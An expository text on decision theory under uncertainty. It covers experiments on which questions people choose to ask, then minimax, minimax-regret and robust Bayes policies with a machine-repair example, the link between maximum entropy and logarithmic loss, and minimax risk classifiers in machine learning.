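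In experiments of this kind, participants learn to sort imaginary creatures into two species by their eyes and claws. They then choose one feature to look at before classifying a new specimen. Meder and colleagues give a numerical example from a later experiment, in which 70% of the creatures belong to species A.

| Feature | Form it takes | Probability | Probability of species A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
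| Eye | Rare | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Eye | Common | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Claw | Common | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Claw | Rare | 0.43 | 0.95 |

Looking at the claw reduces entropy by 0.19 bits on average, compared with 0.10 for the eye, because the claw often makes species A almost certain. But species A remains the better guess whichever claw appears, so looking at the claw leaves accuracy at 70%. Looking at the eye raises accuracy to about 77%, because the rare eye makes species B the better guess. Squared error and impact also rank the claw above the eye, so this example is a clear test of probability gain against the other measures.

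Nelson and colleagues ran three experiments. When participants had learned the probabilities by classifying specimens and getting feedback, probability gain predicted their choices better than the other theories did, and better than a rule of thumb that favours the question most likely to give certainty. The preference for probability gain held up in further tests, but people behaved differently when they read the probabilities as summary statistics.

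Later work confirmed that presentation matters a great deal. Meder and colleagues report that probability gain still reliably predicts people's choices after hundreds of learning trials. In 2017, Wu and colleagues gave people the probabilities in words and numbers or in pictures of frequencies. The share who chose the question with the higher probability gain ranged from about 20% to about 90%, depending on the format. Choosing at random would give 50%, so at 20% most people consistently preferred the other question, and confusion or carelessness can't fully explain the variation.

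The results from experience may mean that people ask questions that reduce the Bayes risk of the decision they face, since these participants were about to classify a specimen and wanted to be right. If so, changing the payoffs should change their questions. Researchers tested this by paying more for correctly identifying one species than the other. People who had learned from feedback about the true species still tended to look at the feature that was best for accuracy, even when another would have earned them more. Those who had learned with the unequal payoffs chose the feature that paid best, but when the payoffs later became equal, they tended to keep choosing it even though it no longer paid best. Participants' choices seem to have depended more on the losses they had learned with than on the losses they faced.

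## The belief with the greatest Bayes risk

So far, the owner has had a definite belief p. Someone without a belief they trust can look for a policy that limits the expected loss in every state. The lowest limit anyone can guarantee is the greatest value of the Bayes risk U over all beliefs.

In a two-player game, an opponent chooses the belief p, and the owner chooses an action, possibly at random, then pays the opponent the expected loss. If the owner knows p before choosing, they take a Bayes act and pay U(p), so the opponent should choose a belief that maximizes U, which statisticians call a least favourable belief. If instead the opponent knows the owner's policy, but not how any coin toss will land, the opponent puts all the probability on the state where that policy does worst. The owner should then choose a minimax policy, one whose worst expected loss is as small as possible.

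The owner cannot gain by having to choose first. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that, with finitely many states and actions, they do not lose by it either:

max over p of U(p) = min over policies of the worst expected loss

A short proof uses the set S of available loss vectors, together with everything at least as bad. Let V be the smallest worst-case loss of any policy. No point of S has all its losses below V, so some line (or plane) separates S from the region where every loss is below V. As in the earlier argument about S, this is a line of equal expected loss for some belief p\*. Every policy has an expected loss of at least V under p\*, so U(p\*) is at least V. No belief has a Bayes risk above V, because the minimax policy's expected loss is at most V under every belief.

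Concavity makes a least favourable belief easy to find. If U is higher at q than at p, it rises immediately as one moves from p towards q, because its graph lies on or above the line segment joining the graph's points at p and q. A search that keeps increasing U therefore cannot get stuck at a local maximum lower than the global one. If several beliefs are least favourable, so is every mixture of them.

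### Loss and regret

The owner's Bayes risk, min(2, 10p), reaches its maximum of 2 at p = 0.2 and stays there up to p = 1. The minimax policy is to repair the machine, which gives a loss of 2 whether it is faulty or sound. The cost of uncertainty, which excludes the loss that even a fully informed owner would bear, peaks only at p = 0.2, where it is 1.6. If the owner repairs with probability r, the expected avoidable loss is 8(1 − r) for a faulty machine and 2r for a sound one. These are equal at r = 0.8, and any other r makes one of them larger.

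| Policy | Loss if faulty | Loss if sound | Avoidable loss if faulty | Avoidable loss if sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Leave | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Repair with probability 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Decision theorists call the avoidable loss "regret", so the last policy is the minimax regret policy. Subtracting the unavoidable loss never changes a Bayes act, but it can change which belief is least favourable, and so which policy is safest.

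Both criteria have odd consequences. The minimax loss policy depends on costs the owner cannot affect. Suppose the owner owes the manufacturer a bonus of 5 if the machine is sound. The losses become (2, 7) for repairing and (10, 5) for leaving, and the minimax policy is now to repair with probability 0.5, for an expected loss of 6 in either state. The bonus has no effect on regret, but regret depends on options the owner does not use. If the owner could also replace the machine, with losses (1, 6), the smallest loss for a faulty machine would fall from 2 to 1. The minimax regret policy would then repair with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8, although it would never replace the machine.

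Tests also have very different values under the two criteria. Van Rooyen uses the minimax theorem to equate the smallest worst-case loss of any decision rule based on an experiment with the greatest expected Bayes risk after the experiment, over all priors. For the earlier test with 90% detection, the expected Bayes risk is min(10p, 0.4 + 2.4p, 2). Its greatest value is still 2, so an owner who minimizes the worst loss ignores the test and always repairs.

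With avoidable losses, the expression becomes min(8p, 0.4 + 0.4p, 2 − 2p), which peaks at 0.67 when p is two thirds. The test therefore reduces the minimax regret from 1.6 to 0.67. The owner achieves this by repairing after every positive result and after one in six negative results.

### Choosing from a set of beliefs

A minimax policy allows for every belief, including those the owner has good reason to rule out. Grünwald and Dawid restrict the opponent to a set Γ of candidate beliefs, and call a policy "robust Bayes" if it minimizes the worst expected loss over Γ. Suppose the owner knows only that the fault probability is at most 0.1. Within that range U is greatest at 0.1, where the Bayes act is to leave the machine alone. Leaving it alone has an expected loss of at most 1 throughout the range, so the owner no longer needs to spend 2 on a repair.

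Their general result concerns a saddle point. This is a belief p\* in Γ and a policy a\* such that a\* is a Bayes act for p\*, and no belief in Γ gives a\* a greater expected loss than p\* does. Writing L(p,a) for the expected loss of policy a under belief p, we have for every p in Γ

U(p) ≤ L(p,a\*) ≤ L(p\*,a\*) = U(p\*)

So p\* has the greatest Bayes risk in Γ, and the expected loss of a\* is at most U(p\*) under every belief in Γ. Any other policy has an expected loss of at least U(p\*) under p\*, so a\* is robust Bayes.

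With finitely many states and actions and bounded losses, a saddle point exists if Γ is convex and contains its limit points. To see why convexity matters, suppose the owner knows only that the machine comes from one of two workshops, with fault probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. The cost of uncertainty is 0.8 at 0.1 and 1 at 0.5. The Bayes act for 0.5 is to repair, but repairing has an expected avoidable loss of 1.8 if the fault probability is 0.1. Repairing with probability 0.8 has a lower worst case, because its expected avoidable loss is 1.6 for either workshop. If Γ also contains every mixture of the two beliefs, it includes 0.2, where the cost of uncertainty is 1.6, and the result holds again.

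Even when a saddle point exists, not every Bayes act for p\* is robust. At p = 0.2 every mixture of repairing and leaving the machine is a Bayes act, and each mixture is a different line touching the corner of the graph of C. The minimax regret policy is the mixture whose line is level. This ambiguity can't occur if the graph has no corner at p\*, because only one line touches it there. One of Grünwald and Dawid's theorems therefore assumes that U is differentiable at p\* along a line through p\* from each other candidate. It also covers losses without an upper bound, such as the logarithmic loss. Their other theorems for infinitely many states replace differentiability with conditions on how expected losses behave as beliefs converge.

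The owner can also measure regret against the best action for each candidate belief, rather than the best action for each state. The opponent then chooses weights on the candidates. In this game, the Bayes risk is DeGroot's information, the expected value of learning which candidate is right. The two models in the earlier ensemble gave fault probabilities of 0.05 and 0.35. Their disagreement was 0.75 with equal weights, and no other weights make it larger. An owner who tosses a fair coin to decide on a repair has a regret of 0.75 whichever model is right.

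With logarithmic loss, this is the redundancy–capacity theorem of information theory. A sender who doesn't know which of several sources produces the messages must use a code that is longer than necessary, on average, for some of the sources. If the code is chosen to make the largest of these average excesses as small as possible, that excess equals the greatest amount of information that a message can carry about its source.

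### Fixed averages

People often know the averages of certain quantities but not the whole distribution. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that they adopt the distribution with the greatest Shannon entropy among those with the right averages. Flemming Topsøe showed in 1979 that this distribution is also the safest forecast under logarithmic loss, and Grünwald and Dawid give a short proof.

Let Γ be the set of all distributions under which the quantities t₁(θ), t₂(θ) and so on have averages τ₁, τ₂ and so on. Suppose that one of them has the form

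p\*(θ) = exp(α₀ + Σ αⱼtⱼ(θ))

With finitely many states, such a distribution exists unless the averages are at the very edge of what is possible. If the true distribution is any p in Γ, the expected loss of a forecaster who reports p\* is

−Σ p(θ) log p\*(θ) = −α₀ − Σ αⱼτⱼ

The right-hand side does not depend on p, and setting p = p\* shows that it equals the entropy H(p\*). An honest report of p has an expected loss of H(p), which cannot exceed the expected loss from reporting p\*. So H(p) ≤ H(p\*), and p\* has the greatest entropy in Γ. Any other report has an expected loss of more than H(p\*) if p\* is the true distribution, so p\* is also the report with the smallest worst-case loss.

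Suppose a repair takes 1, 2 or 3 hours, and a forecaster knows only that the average is 2.25 hours. Of the distributions with that average, the one with the greatest entropy gives the three times probabilities of 0.216, 0.318 and 0.466. If the forecaster reports this distribution, the expected logarithmic loss is 1.05 under any true distribution with the same average, such as one with probabilities of 0, 0.75 and 0.25.

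Grünwald and Dawid extended this from Shannon's entropy to the Bayes risk for any loss, under the conditions above. When Γ fixes the averages of the quantities tⱼ(θ), a Bayes act for p\* is robust if its loss is a constant plus a weighted sum of those quantities, because its expected loss is then the same for every belief in Γ. For the repair times, their formulas give a different least favourable belief for each loss.

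| Loss | Probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 hours | Greatest Bayes risk | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.216, 0.318, 0.466 | 1.05 | Report these probabilities |
| Brier score | 0.208, 0.333, 0.458 | 0.64 | Report these probabilities |
| Zero-one | 0.167, 0.417, 0.417 | 0.58 | Name 2 hours a third of the time, otherwise 3 |

In the last row, 2 and 3 hours are equally probable, so naming either is a Bayes act. But always naming 2 hours would be wrong every time if repairs took 1 or 3 hours, and always naming 3 hours would be wrong 75% of the time under (0, 0.75, 0.25). The robust policy is wrong 58% of the time in every case.

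For the Brier score, the probabilities lie on a straight line unless the average is above 2⅔ hours, where the line would give 1 hour a negative probability. In that case, the least favourable belief gives 1 hour a probability of zero, and the robust forecast has a smaller expected loss under every other candidate than under p\*.

### Maximum entropy as a belief

Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether people should maximize entropy, but they allow that those who already accept the robust Bayes criterion may see the result as a justification for doing so. The result supports maximizing Shannon's entropy only for people whose loss is logarithmic, such as designers of codes and Kelly's gambler. People with other losses should maximize a different function, as the table shows.

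The result also justifies a policy rather than a belief. The least favourable fault probability is 0.5 for the bystander who names the machine's state, 0.2 for an owner who minimizes regret, and two thirds for the same owner when the test is available. One person could face all three problems with the same machine, but could not consistently hold all three beliefs about it. Grünwald and Dawid regard the safety of the forecast as more fundamental than the fact that it has the greatest entropy.

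They also acknowledge that minimax rules have problems. An owner who ignores a good test and always repairs the machine acts as if an enemy had chosen it. Restricting Γ to beliefs that fit the evidence makes the rule less pessimistic, but someone has to choose those beliefs, and the policy may depend heavily on the most extreme one included.

A more serious objection is that maximizing entropy can conflict with Bayes' rule. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised a problem of this kind in 1971. An owner who knows nothing about the repair times maximizes entropy by giving each a probability of one third. Suppose the owner will soon learn the average and then maximize entropy again. The new probability of 2 hours will be one third if the average is exactly 2, and lower otherwise. But under Bayes' rule, the possible new probabilities must average to the old one. The owner can satisfy both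 rules only by already being certain that the average is 2.

Changing the loss does not remove the difficulty. Under the Brier score, the probability of 2 hours is one third for averages between 1⅓ and 2⅔ hours and lower for averages outside that range, so the owner would have to be certain in advance that the average was within it. Grünwald and Dawid accept that the conflict carries over to their general setting, and quote a referee's remark that they "spread it to a new level of abstraction and generality". They answer that the conflict does not affect the mathematical connection between the two problems.

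Sakthivadivel (2025), in *The Relation of Bias with Risk in Empirically Constrained Inferences*, states that the maximum entropy method is consistent with Bayes' rule, citing Jaynes, and argues that the alternatives introduce correlations that the data do not support. The paper relies on a theorem about large samples. Suppose each repair is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 3 hours, and a very large number of independent repairs average 2.25 hours. By Bayes' rule, the shares of repairs that took 1, 2 and 3 hours were almost certainly close to 0.216, 0.318 and 0.466, the probabilities with the greatest entropy for that average.

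This reconciles the two rules in the case it describes, because an owner who knows that the three times are equally likely is nearly certain in advance that the average will be close to 2. It does not reconcile them for an owner who has no idea what the average will be, which is the case in the objection. Sakthivadivel's proof of optimality also requires measuring the error in a predicted distribution by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, so, like Topsøe's result, it depends on logarithmic loss.

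Another defence, which Sakthivadivel attributes to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, treats maximum entropy as a method for supposing something rather than learning it. The owner would be asking what to expect if the average were 2.25, and the answers to such questions need not average back to a prior. But the owner would still need Bayes' rule after learning the real average.

### Classifiers built for the worst case

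Machine learning researchers use the game to design classifiers with guarantees. In *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification* (Mazuelas, Shen and Pérez, 2020), the state is an input together with its correct label, and the action is a rule for labelling inputs. The set Γ contains every joint distribution of inputs and labels for which the averages of chosen features lie within intervals estimated from the training data. A "minimax risk classifier" is the rule with the smallest worst-case expected loss over Γ. That worst-case loss equals the greatest Bayes risk in Γ, and it is an upper limit on the classifier's true expected loss if Γ contains the true distribution. With zero-one loss, this is an upper limit on the error rate.

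Logistic regression is the case of logarithmic loss in which every distribution in Γ has the same input frequencies as the training data. This simplifies training but weakens the guarantee because, as Mazuelas and colleagues point out, such a Γ cannot contain the true distribution when the sample is finite. Wider intervals make Γ more likely to contain the true distribution, but they give the opponent more distributions to choose from, which raises the limit.

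These classifiers have been slow to train with zero-one loss, because each training example adds one constraint for every non-empty set of labels. Each example adds 1,023 constraints with 10 labels and more than 10³⁰ with 100 labels. Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2025), in *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers*, start with a few constraints and add only those that the current solution violates. To find the worst violation for an example, they sort the labels by score and add them to a set one at a time for as long as this increases the violation. Their method was up to 10 times faster on large data sets in general, and about 100 times faster with many labels.

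*Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to a family of losses between zero-one and logarithmic loss. The loss is β(1 − h^(1/β)), where h is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. At β = 1 this is the classifier's chance of error if it picks a label at random with its stated probabilities, and as β grows it approaches the logarithmic loss. Losses in the middle of the range handle wrong labels in the training data better than logarithmic loss does. Earlier ways of training with them led to non-convex problems and often fitted complex data poorly, but the minimax version is convex.

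The paper also works out the least favourable belief for each classifier. With β = 2 and two labels, a classifier that gives one label a probability of 0.9 is the best response to a belief of 0.75. The loss is not proper, so the Bayes act exaggerates the belief. The loss is never less than the chance of error, so its worst-case value is an upper bound on the error rate if Γ contains the true distribution. In tests with neural networks on large benchmark data sets, the method was accurate and trained faster than earlier methods for these losses. Its probabilities were also closer to the actual frequencies, especially when some training labels were wrong.
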